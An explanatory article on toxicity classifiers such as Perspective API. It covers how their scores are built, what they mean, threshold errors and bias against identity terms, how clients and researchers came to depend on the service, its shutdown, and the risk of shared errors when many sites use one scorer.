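# Reliance on external toxicity scorers such as Perspective API, and how their errors spread

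## What a toxicity scorer returns and how pipelines use it

A toxicity scorer is a trained classifier that returns a number, normally between 0 and 1, for how toxic a text is. Websites use these scores to moderate comments, AI developers use them to clean training data and test language models, and social scientists use them to measure how people treat each other online. Many of these users rely on an external scorer, which somebody else built and they call over the internet or download. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

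A toxicity scorer is one step in a pipeline that leads from a text to a decision, a dataset or a published result. If it scores a text wrongly, the error carries into later steps until a person or some other check catches it, and some pipelines have no such check. How far the error spreads depends on what the score represents and how the pipeline uses it.

### How people's labels become a score

Perspective's models are trained on human ratings of comments. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) uses interviews, documentation and public code to reconstruct how Jigsaw made the first models. Jigsaw asked workers on a crowdsourcing site to rate comments, some from Wikipedia's article discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. Jigsaw later described a slightly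 different scheme in its developer notes, which survive as a copy in ModsysML's *Google*, an integration guide for a moderation console. In that scheme, three to ten raters mark whether a comment has a given attribute, and the label is the share who said yes, so six out of ten gives 0.6.

A model then learns to predict the label from the wording. It outputs a score s for each comment, and training compares s with the label y using a loss such as −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]. With a label of 0.6, this loss is smallest when s is 0.6. Training adjusts the model's weights until the total loss over millions of comments is low, and the model picks up whatever features of the text tend to accompany high labels, including insults and features that merely occur in the same comments as insults.

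Jigsaw has changed the model behind Perspective more than once. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that reads a comment as raw bytes instead of looking up words in a fixed vocabulary, partly so that it can handle misspellings and emojis. The model pools neighbouring bytes into blocks of up to four and passes the result through a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Its final layer can output a separate number for each attribute. The training set held 38 million labelled records, heavily skewed towards English. Jigsaw took them from comments that client sites had sent to the service without opting out of storage, translated them into several languages and had human annotators label them. Comments from client sites therefore helped shape the scores those sites later received.

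By 2021, six attributes had reached what Jigsaw called production status: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Jigsaw's public website for Perspective API, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, also lists "sexually explicit", which Rieder and Skop found was not yet in production. A separate set of models came from the *New York Times*, which shared 16 million comments that its moderators had handled. These models predict attributes such as "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject". Other news outlets later used the "likely to reject" model, in effect applying the *Times*'s moderation standards to their own comments. Most research uses only the toxicity score.

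### The definition and the labellers' instructions

On the Perspective API website, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

The labellers' instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, were looser than the public definition. They covered a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of 241 papers that use or study the service, points out that the "and" of the public definition has become an "or". Under the instructions, a rude remark counts as toxic even if nobody would leave over it, and so does a polite one that people would leave over.

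The gap between the public definition and the labellers' wording affects which posts get flagged. Discourse, a maker of forum software, warns in the notes for its Perspective plugin that the standard toxicity model, at default thresholds, would flag an affectionate post because it contains a swear word, while the severe toxicity model would let it through. The post is not toxic under the public definition, but a rater following the labellers' wording might well have marked it as toxic.

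Toxic comments may not always make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others in which people spent less time on social media after experimenters removed toxic content from their feeds. Abuse may still drive some people away, but the result suggests that the same comment can repel one reader and hold another. Whether a comment is "likely to make someone leave" would then depend on the reader as well as the text, and the answer would depend on whom Jigsaw asked. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that groups with a history of being harassed, such as LGBTQ+ people and young adults, were more likely to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan. Averaging ten raters' judgments into one label hides these differences.

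The raters judged each comment without the surrounding conversation, and Perspective scores comments the same way. "Typical of you" gets the same score whether a friend is teasing or a stranger is writing to someone who has had a week of threats. The request format has a field for context, but according to the developer notes, filling it in has no effect. Jigsaw's stated reason for looking only at single comments was privacy, which is fair, and Hartmann and colleagues grant that most classifiers of the period worked like this. They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so an insult at the end of a long post would not have affected the score. Jigsaw's published documentation omits this limit.

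### What a score of 0.8 means

Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives the example of a comment calling someone an idiot, which might score 0.8, "indicating that 8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". On this reading, the score predicts the share of readers who would find a comment toxic rather than how bad the comment is, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can outscore a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

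Even when read as a forecast, a toxicity score depends on a reference population, and Jigsaw chose an artificial one. Citing Jigsaw's release notes, Hartmann and colleagues report that it normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a proportion found on hardly any website.

Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose s really is the chance that a comment is toxic when half of all comments are. Move to a site where only a share π is toxic, and suppose that the toxic and the harmless comments there otherwise resemble those in the reference set. Bayes' rule then gives the chance on the new site as

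p = sπ / [sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)].

When 5% of comments are toxic, a comment scored 0.7 has about an 11% chance of being toxic, and one scored 0.9 has about a 32% chance. The chance reaches 50% only at a score of 0.95. The second assumption is a strong one, so these figures indicate the direction and rough size of the effect and should not be used to convert real scores.

In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) ran Perspective over 8.93 million tweets aimed at candidates in the 2017 British general election. They drew 1,000 tweets spread evenly across the range of scores and had five trained annotators label them using Jigsaw's definition. They then took the majority vote and fitted a curve from score to the observed chance of toxicity. A tweet scored at about 0.7 had about a 0.2 chance of being toxic. That is near what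 the formula gives for traffic that is one-tenth toxic, but this may be a coincidence, because the annotators were not Jigsaw's raters and often disagreed with each other. The strictest found 103 toxic tweets in the sample and the most lenient found 12.

The same tweets show that a scorer can rank texts well even when its scores are badly off as probabilities. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perspective reached a respectable 0.899. But Vidgen and colleagues conclude that the scores are only ordinal, so a higher score means a higher chance of abuse, but a doubled score need not mean a doubled chance. They recommend labelling a sample of one's own data and refitting the scores to it. Refitting wasn't meant to improve the ranking and didn't, but on held-out tweets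 it cut the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, from 0.25 to 0.06.

### What a website does with the number

As Google's *Get started with Perspective API* explains, a program only has to send Perspective the text and the names of the attributes to score, and Perspective returns the scores. The site then decides what to do with them.

Pipelines rely on the score least when they use it only as a hint to a human moderator. Disqus, a company that runs comment sections for other websites, shows it as a tag on the moderator's screen. A tool that Jigsaw built with the *New York Times* has sliders that let an editor select all the comments below a certain score and handle them together. A person still makes the decision, but an editor who approves two hundred low-scored comments at once hasn't really read them.

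A busier site may send only some comments to moderators. It picks a threshold, the score above which the pipeline treats a text as toxic. Moderators read the comments that score near it, while software publishes those well below and removes those well above. Jigsaw's developer notes describe gentler versions. A site with few moderators might publish everything under 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A large publisher might read every comment but spend longer on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the scores are uncertain. Sites that use systems like these give the least attention to the scorer's confident mistakes, which should concern them most.

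 A harmless comment that scores 0.97 goes straight to removal, and no moderator ever sees it.

In a fully automatic pipeline, the site deletes or hides any comment that scores above the threshold, without human review. If the score is wrong, the author loses the comment unless the site offers an appeal.

Some sites use the score before or after moderation. *El País* and Coral Talk, a commenting platform for news publishers, warn commenters while they can still change their wording, and the Discourse plugin can ask people whether they are sure they want to post. Jigsaw's browser extension Tune let readers choose how much toxicity they wanted to see. A mistaken warning is annoying, but the commenter can usually ignore it.

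Jigsaw advised against full automation from early on. On the undated website of Conversation AI, the research group behind Perspective, staff recommended against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors", and suggested helping moderators choose what to review instead. The later developer notes also warn against using scores to judge a person's character, but their advice on automation is narrower. They say that Perspective is "not intended for fully automated moderation" and that sites should build in ways for people to catch mistakes. That wording leaves room for a good deal of automation. If a site holds comments that score 0.9 or higher and automatically publishes the rest, nobody looks for the toxic comments that scored 0.6.

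Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* contrasts Perspective with tools for enforcing specific policies and says Perspective is meant to predict how others in a conversation will perceive a comment. A site that removes comments by score is enforcing that prediction, even if its written rules set a different standard.

Hartmann and colleagues found three main uses of toxicity scorers outside moderation. AI developers remove texts that score above a threshold from a language model's training data (29 papers). Researchers evaluate language models by scoring their output (61 papers). Social scientists measure toxicity in public speech, for instance by tracking it in political posts over time (50 papers). In all three uses, the score may determine the result without anyone reading the text.

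### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The choice of threshold varies. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) put the usual range in research at 0.5 to 0.7. Jigsaw suggested that social scientists try 0.7 or 0.9, and that people filtering training data use 0.9 or 0.95, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. Ordinary text scores far below any of these thresholds. In a random sample of tweets from non-German-speaking European countries, Nogara and colleagues found a median score of about 0.023. Few texts score near the threshold, and in small datasets a slight shift in the threshold can change the result. Vidgen and colleagues counted ten toxic tweets aimed at the British candidate Ivan Lewis with a threshold of 0.7, and two with 0.8.

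The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the pipeline flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it fails to flag. As the threshold rises, the false positive rate falls or stays the same, while the false negative rate rises or stays the same. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) links false positives to over-moderation, which silences legitimate speech, and false negatives to under-moderation, which leaves people exposed to abuse.

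A scorer's false positive and false negative rates don't determine what fraction of its flags are right, because that also depends on how common toxicity is. In an invented example, a scorer has a false positive rate of 3% and a false negative rate of 20%. On a site with 10,000 comments, 5% of them toxic, it catches 400 of the 500 toxic comments and wrongly flags 285 of the 9,500 harmless ones, so about 58% of its flags are right. On a test set of 10,000 comments that is half toxic, the same scorer catches 4,000 toxic comments and wrongly flags 150 harmless ones, so about 96% of its flags are right.

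| | Site, 5% toxic | Test set, 50% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments caught | 400 | 4,000 |
| Toxic comments missed | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 285 | 150 |
| Share of flags that are right | 58% | 96% |

The scorer is no worse on the site than on the test set. There are just many more harmless comments for it to be wrong about. In general, with a share π of toxic comments, a false negative rate m and a false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is

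π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

If only 1% of the comments were toxic, the share would fall to 21%. A developer can correctly report 96% from a balanced test set, but a site that expects the same from its own traffic will get a much lower figure. The example is also optimistic because it assumes that both error rates stay the same on new material.

The effect of the 285 wrong flags depends on how the pipeline uses the score. If moderators review every flagged comment, they read 685 comments, clear 285 of them and never see the 100 that the scorer missed. If the pipeline removes flagged comments automatically, it removes 285 harmless ones.

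Wrong flags may not be spread evenly over harmless comments, though the example so far has assumed they are. Early in Perspective's history, users found that it wrongly flagged harmless comments containing identity terms, words that name a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", even though Jigsaw had checked its raters' labels for accuracy. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a second audit traced the problem to the training data, where most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic. Even if every label were right, the model would still learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity.

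Suppose that 500 of the site's harmless comments name a group, and that their false positive rate is 12% instead of 3%. The pipeline wrongly flags 60 of them instead of 15, which brings the site's total to 330 wrong flags if nothing else changes. Comments that name a group are about 5% of the harmless comments but receive 18% of the wrong flags. The site's overall false positive rate rises from 3% to about 3.5%, and an operator who tracks only that figure could easily attribute the change to noise.

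## Who relied on Perspective, and what sharing one scorer does

If a site removes a harmless comment, its author can often post it on another site. That helps little if the other site uses the same scorer, and many sites used Perspective over the past decade.

### Publishers and their software suppliers

Perspective arrived when news sites were closing their comment sections. In its launch post, *When computers learn to swear*, Google attributed the closures to the money, labour and time needed to find abuse among millions of comments. Fortune (2017) gave much the same explanation in covering the *New York Times*'s use of Jigsaw's technology. Rieder and Skop trace the project to a meeting between the Conversation AI group and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The project also suited Google's business. Lucas Dixon, the group's founder, told Rieder and Skop that "a healthy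 internet is a good internet for Google", because people might otherwise retreat to closed platforms.

Jigsaw (2021) announced in a press release that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, or about 5,800 a second. Requests can outnumber comments, because a site that scores a draft, warns its author and scores the new version makes two requests for one comment. The release also describes what several clients did with the scores and what they gained.

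| Client | Use of the score | Result that Jigsaw reported |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | Ranks comments for moderators and approves those most likely to pass | About a third more articles open to comments |
| Coral, in a study with the newspaper group McClatchy | Warns commenters before they post | 40% of users changed their comment |
| OpenWeb, which runs comment sections | Warns commenters before they post | Of those who edited, 44.7% replaced or removed offensive words and 7.6% rewrote the comment |
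| FACEIT, a gaming platform | Warns or bans players, who can appeal to a moderator | 20% fewer toxic messages |
| Cofina, a Portuguese publisher | Moderates comments in sports and financial newspapers | 60% less need for human moderation |

These are success stories from a company release that gives little detail on how anyone measured them. Nearly half of the OpenWeb users who edited their comments did something other than remove the offensive words or start again, and Jigsaw didn't explain what. Some may have disguised the words. Coral illustrated its post about Perspective with an animation of a commenter trying to get a swear word through by putting full stops inside it. FACEIT went furthest in acting on the scores, since a player could lose access to the platform because of a high score.

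Perspective spread largely through software suppliers. Coral, which Vox Media bought in 2019, told customers that it served nearly 50 publishers in 12 countries, and Rieder and Skop list the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* among them. Rieder and Skop also found Perspective in a Twitter service that let outside developers hide replies. Disqus' *Toxic Mod Filter* uses Perspective too, and in 2021 VentureBeat listed Disqus, the *Times*, Vox Media and OpenWeb as users.

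The suppliers often chose the threshold as well. Coral's documentation page *Toxic Comments* gives a default of 0.8. Gravity Forms' *Moderation Add-On Settings Reference* gives a default of 0.5 for its tool that screens web form entries. Discourse suggests about 0.85 for warning people and 0.9 for flagging their posts. A publisher that keeps the default accepts its supplier's judgment of how much risk to take.

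Rieder and Skop foresaw this dependence. The *Times* had a huge archive of moderation decisions to offer Google, so it could deal with the company more or less as an equal, while a small publisher had to take the models as they were. They worried about what the media scholar Efrat Nechushtai calls infrastructural capture, in which news organisations can't operate without services from the companies they are supposed to scrutinise. They also worried that one set of ideas about healthy conversation would spread across the internet. Still, they thought Perspective left its clients much more freedom than the hidden systems inside social media platforms, because each site decided what to do with a score. But they asked what would happen if Google stopped the project.

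### What researchers used it for

Researchers came to depend on Perspective too. Hartmann and colleagues tried to count the papers that used it and arrived at 241. They found 768 records by searching the ACL Anthology, which collects papers on computational linguistics, and two general databases, Web of Science and OpenAlex. They removed 216 duplicates, and automatic rules removed another 51, for instance for off-topic titles. Of the remaining 501, they rejected 47 on the title and abstract, could not obtain 57, and checked the text of 397. They excluded 168 because the researchers hadn't used Perspective. Most of these studies had only used datasets that Jigsaw released for model-building competitions on the site Kaggle. Tracing datasets back to their original publications added 12 papers to the 229 that were left.

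The first author sorted the papers by hand, mostly from the passages around each mention of Perspective. A language model also sorted them as a check. Its labels matched the author's 97% of the time on whether a paper used Perspective, but only 80% of the time on how the paper used it. The team reviewed every disagreement and changed three labels. The total is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by use, but it is probably an undercount, because the team couldn't get 57 papers and their search terms missed another 12.

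In the largest group, 83 papers, researchers tested Perspective as a baseline for comparison with other systems. Hartmann and colleagues argue that such tests do little to show that the toxicity score is valid. If a test set is labeled for hate speech, a good result shows that Perspective tracks hate speech. If it is labeled for toxicity, the labels usually derive from Jigsaw's own annotation scheme, so a good result mainly shows that Perspective learned that scheme.

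Another 140 papers, or 58% of the total, used Perspective as a measuring instrument. Of these, 61 evaluated language models, 50 were social science studies and 29 filtered training data. The remaining 18 papers critique the service. These counts leave out indirect use. RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, two widely used tests of language models, have Perspective built in, so a developer who reports a toxicity result from either is relying on it.

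Many people chose Perspective because it was free, fast and easy to use. Jigsaw would raise a researcher's quota on request, so even scoring millions of posts cost nothing. Hartmann and colleagues contrast this with Amazon's Rekognition, which charges for each item, though the comparison is odd because Rekognition analyses images. Perspective returned a score in about a tenth of a second. A researcher could send it raw text, eventually in any of 18 languages, and get back one number.

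Perspective also benefited from its backers' reputation. Jigsaw belonged to Google, had worked with the Wikimedia Foundation on the early research and could point to the *Times* as a client. The review says these connections gave Perspective credibility before anyone had validated it. Once studies and standard tests used Perspective, researchers who wanted comparable results had to use it too. The evidence for this last point is qualitative, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge, and merit must have played some part. They cite one evaluation on real-world data in which Perspective did badly at finding hate speech but still beat the academic models.

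They also admit to a "visibility bias" in their own critique. Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, training data and tests for bias, which gave outsiders much to criticise. Nobody has comparable evidence about its closed competitors, so the amount of criticism is poor evidence that Perspective was worse than those competitors.

### The closure

Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, but Jigsaw accepted requests for access and higher quotas only until February. According to Moderation API, a company trying to win over Perspective's users, Jigsaw announced the shutdown about a month before that cut-off, so clients had roughly a year to find a replacement.

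Jigsaw attributes the decision to advances in AI, "less demand for a standalone tool", and a shift in its mission to new problems. It gives no usage figures to support the claim about demand. It offers no direct help with migration, although it mentions that tools "inspired by Perspective's capabilities" exist.

Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining data on score distributions. They would also like it to fund a successor for a while, or hand the project to a group that can maintain it. Such a transfer has a precedent in Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models that began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. In the meantime, they have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but the archive can't be used to score new ones.

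Some software makers are already moving away from Perspective. Discourse has been contacting customers who used its Perspective plugin and directing them to workflows in which a general AI model judges posts. One forum operator objected that Perspective was their only toxicity tool and that Gemini Flash 2.0, a Google language model, hadn't been good enough for their community. A staff member suggested trying a newer version. The maintainers of a Perspective module for Drupal, a system for building websites, have marked it obsolete and no longer support it.

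OpenWeb has released its own moderation language model, Aida, to all partners that use its community products. It presents Aida as a response to problems that generative AI has caused publishers, and does not connect it with the closure. OpenWeb says Aida works alongside more than 25 other models, signals from readers and profiles of commenters, so a single score probably has less influence there than on a site that only installed a plugin. Coral does not appear to have announced a replacement.

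### When sites make the same mistakes

The closure affects every client on the same day. Critics often compare shared algorithms to a farming monoculture, in which one disease can destroy the whole harvest, and the closure is a similar shock. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argue that sharing can do damage even when nothing goes wrong. They define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and prove that the group's decisions can get worse when everyone adopts one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for any one member acting alone.

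Their main example is hiring, where employers compete for the same applicants. Separate algorithms make partly different mistakes, so employers together have more information about which applicants are good. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to comment sections, which don't compete in this way, because one newspaper publishing a comment doesn't stop another from publishing the same person.

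A second argument, about the people who are turned away, carries over more easily. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) associate it mainly with the philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors, including Deborah Hellman (Creel and Hellman, 2022). An applicant whom one firm's algorithm rejects can try the next firm, but if every firm uses the same algorithm, the next firm will reject the applicant too. Creel and Hellman think this is wrong even if the people shut out have no race, gender or other social trait in common. On their view, a commenter whom every site blocks over a quirk of spelling would have a complaint, even though nobody has discriminated against a group.

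Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this worry into a measurement. They use the term outcome homogenisation for the tendency of the same people to get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. Each such case is a systemic failure. Suppose there are k decision-makers, and decision-maker i fails a share fᵢ of people. The measure is

H = (share of people whom all k fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ).

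The denominator is the share of people all k would fail if the failures were independent. H is therefore 1 when failures fall on the same people as often as chance predicts, and above 1 when they do so more often.

Suppose that five sites each wrongly block 5% of harmless comments and, for simplicity, that each comment goes to all five. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five block a harmless comment is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If they use one scorer with one threshold and no human review, they all block the same 5%, and H is 0.05 / 0.05⁵ = 160,000.

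| Sites that wrongly block a harmless comment | Independent mistakes | One scorer, one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 95% |
| One | 20.4% | 0% |
| Two to four | 2.3% | 0% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 5% |

Each site makes the same number of mistakes in both columns. When the mistakes are independent, nearly 23% of harmless comments are wrongly blocked on at least one site, but their authors can almost always publish on another. A shared scorer cuts that share by more than three-quarters, to 5%, but those comments are blocked on every site. Whether this is better depends on how much worse it is to be blocked everywhere than on one site.

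People rarely post the same comment on several sites, but they bring the same dialect, phrasing and interests to each one. Bommasani and colleagues allow for this by following the individual, who may submit something different to each decision-maker. If a scorer gives overly high toxicity scores to the way somebody writes, or to the name of a group they often write about, it will keep flagging that person's comments on every site that uses it.

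Five different scorers can also make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on the same material. In the earlier example, about one harmless comment in nineteen names a social group, and the scorer wrongly flags 12% of those comments and 3% of the rest. If all five scorers have this bias and their mistakes are otherwise independent, all five will flag only about 1.3 in a million harmless comments. But that is 26 times what we would expect from their overall error rates alone, and about 98% of the comments that all five wrongly flag name a group.

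Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared components directly. On three standard datasets for studying algorithmic fairness, models trained on the same data failed the same individuals more often than chance would predict, and sharing data reliably made this worse. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. When they built several systems on one foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to different tasks, the results were mixed and depended heavily on how the model was adapted. Training only a simple final layer on top of the unchanged model gave more uniform outcomes than retraining the model for each task.

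Replacing Perspective may not make sites' errors independent. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, is trained on data from Jigsaw's three Kaggle competitions. Discourse built a toxicity feature on Detoxify and found that it worked well for sites with no tolerance for toxicity but flagged too much in more lenient communities. The company therefore planned to drop it. If many sites now move to a few general language models, the overlap in their errors could depend on how differently each site instructs or adapts the model.

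### How far the argument applies to moderation

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the danger of monoculture. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether employers use one algorithm or ninety, although monoculture changes which ten. Under a shared ranking, the runner-up at the first firm gets the job at the second.

This reply works well for jobs, but it assumes a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if each firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, more people would find work when firms used different algorithms. They set this case aside because it assumes that variety among algorithms creates jobs. But a comment section that blocks by threshold does fit this case. It has no fixed number of places, so wrongly blocking one person's comment doesn't make room for anyone else's. The reply partly applies where moderators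 work through a ranked queue and publish only what they have time to read.

They also see an advantage in sharing, because discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm determines the outcomes than when many interacting algorithms do. For example, when Jigsaw retrained Perspective to reduce its early trouble with identity terms, all its clients got the new version. With five separate scorers, somebody would have had to find and fix the problem five times. This benefit depends on outsiders being able to test the scorer and on its owner being willing to fix it. Research on the limits of such repairs has barely started. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies in theory how far a learner can overcome correlated errors.

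Real sites also set different thresholds, unlike the five in the example. This reduces the overlap in their errors but doesn't make the errors independent. Suppose the five sites share a scorer but choose thresholds at which they wrongly block 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of harmless comments. Any comment that scores above the highest threshold also scores above the other four, so all five sites block the same 1% of harmless comments. If they used five independent scorers with the same error rates, all five would block only about 1 in 83 million. Sites can avoid this pattern by using different attributes, such as severe toxicity instead of toxicity, or a model of their own. According to Coral, publishers could work with Jigsaw on a dataset drawn from their own comment history.

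Human review makes a bigger difference. On sites that use Coral's plugin, a comment that still scores above the threshold after a warning goes to a moderator, who decides whether to publish it. Suppose all five sites do this, and each team of moderators independently approves 80% of the harmless comments that the scorer holds back. The share that all five block falls from 5% to 0.05 × 0.2⁵, or 16 in a million. The true figure would probably be higher, because moderators see the score next to the comment, and it may sway them all in the same direction. Approved comments also appear late, which matters when a discussion ends the same day.

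Without Perspective, moderation errors wouldn't realistically be independent either. Bommasani and colleagues note that hiring managers often turned down the same people long before any software was involved, partly because of shared biases. Newspaper moderators presumably did the same. The fair comparison is therefore between a shared scorer and several fallible teams or tools whose mistakes overlap to some unknown degree.

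Nobody appears to have measured that overlap for comment moderation. Bommasani and colleagues ran their experiments on research datasets, and most of the debate since then has been about hiring. To calculate H for comment sections, researchers would need to follow the same people across several sites, record what each site blocked, and judge independently which blocks were mistakes. Each site has only its own records, and linking them would mean identifying commenters who may have used a different name on each site.

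## Tests that change only the identity word

Mistakes in a single scorer are much easier to find than mistakes that several sites share, because anyone with access to the scorer can send it sentences and read the scores. One controlled test changes only the group named in a sentence and compares the scores. If "I am a deaf person" scores far above "I am a tall person", the word "deaf" must be the cause, because nothing else has changed.

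*Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2019) lists scores that Perspective gave to sentences of this kind.

| Who the sentence names | "I am ..." | "I will fight for ..." |
|---|---|---|
| A person, or people in general | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Blind | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Deaf | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| With mental illness | 0.62 | 0.54 |

None of these sentences is rude, but naming a disability adds between 0.15 and 0.54 to the score. The sentence about a tall person scored 0.03. A web form using Gravity Forms' default threshold of 0.5 would flag both sentences about mental illness, while a site using Coral's default of 0.8 would flag nothing in the table.

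Jigsaw's slides on the website of Data Council, a conference organiser, also list harmless sentences that a naively trained model scored too high. An announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival was opening that day got 0.82, and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" got 0.46.

### How a group's name comes to count as toxic

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Lucas Dixon and four Jigsaw colleagues measured the imbalance in training data behind such scores. They trained a small neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

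In a separate test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a training comment containing "gay" was toxic:

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

That is roughly 370 toxic comments and 270 harmless ones. The same calculation gives about 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "muslim" and 6% for "heterosexual", though the last figure is based on only about 40 comments.

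If a model's only input were whether a comment contained "gay", its best output for those comments would be 0.58. A real model also uses the other words, which may outweigh "gay" in a long comment. "I am a gay man" has few other words to lower the score. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so the sentence's length raises its score too.

To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added harmless texts containing the affected terms until the share of toxic texts among those containing each term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for each band of comment lengths. The added texts came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%. They added 4,620 texts, less than 4% of the original training set. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen article texts to check whether extra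 data of any kind would help. They trained each version ten times.

For the test itself they wrote template sentences with a gap for the identity term. Some were harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ___"). Filling the gaps with about 50 terms produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then set a threshold for each model and added up how far each term's false positive rate lay from the overall rate:

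Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over the terms t.

The total fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the targeted texts but rose slightly, to 77.7, with the random ones, so the improvement came from the choice of texts. One term can't contribute more than 1, so these totals must be sums over the ten training runs as well as the terms. On that reading, a typical term's false positive rate was about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before the repair and 10 or 11 points away afterwards, so more than two-thirds of the unevenness remained. On ordinary comments, the AUC, the measure of ranking introduced earlier, barely changed, falling from 0.960 to 0.959.

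Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in how it is used. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, inflated scores for comments containing "gay" harm people who want to discuss gay life. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish each one they approve, the inflated scores may get those comments published sooner than others.

### Measuring where the errors fall

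The sum of false positive gaps depends on the threshold, and sites choose different thresholds. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an AUC calculated only on comments that mention a group can miss bias against that group. If every comment containing "gay" scores 0.3 too high, the toxic ones still score above the harmless ones, so the AUC is still high.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, got round this by mixing comments that mention the group with the rest of the test set, which they call the background. They defined three measures, in which "positive" means toxic:

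- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means that the scorer can't tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with harmless comments that mention the group. A low value points to false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the background with toxic comments that mention the group. A low value points to toxic comments that the scorer would miss.

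Suppose two toxic background comments score 0.5 and 0.9, and two harmless comments about the group score 0.6 and 0.2. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four possible toxic-harmless pairs, all except 0.5 and 0.6, so BPSN is 0.75. No threshold can separate the toxic comments from the harmless ones, because any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment at 0.5 also flags the harmless one at 0.6.

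Borkan and colleagues also compared harmless comments about a group with harmless background comments. Their "negative average equality gap" is 0.5 minus the probability that a random one of these background comments scores higher than a random one of these comments about the group. The gap is 0 when neither kind tends to score higher, and 0.5 when the comment about the group always does.

They applied these measures to the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model, using the template sentences. Jigsaw had trained the sixth version with the repair described above.

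| Term | BPSN, version 1 | BPSN, version 6 | Harmless gap, version 1 | Harmless gap, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic background sentence more often than not. This had become uncommon by version 6, but the gap for "gay" hardly moved. It was 0.47, which means that a harmless sentence with the word still scored higher than a harmless background sentence about 97% of the time. The repair moved these sentences below most toxic ones but left them above nearly all other harmless ones. That may be good enough for a site with a high threshold, but anyone who averages the raw scores still gets an inflated figure.

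*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) reports AUCs between 0.96 and 1.0 for every identity term on Perspective's English tests and takes them as a sign of unbiased scoring. If those are subgroup AUCs, they are weak evidence of that, because version 1 had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "gay".

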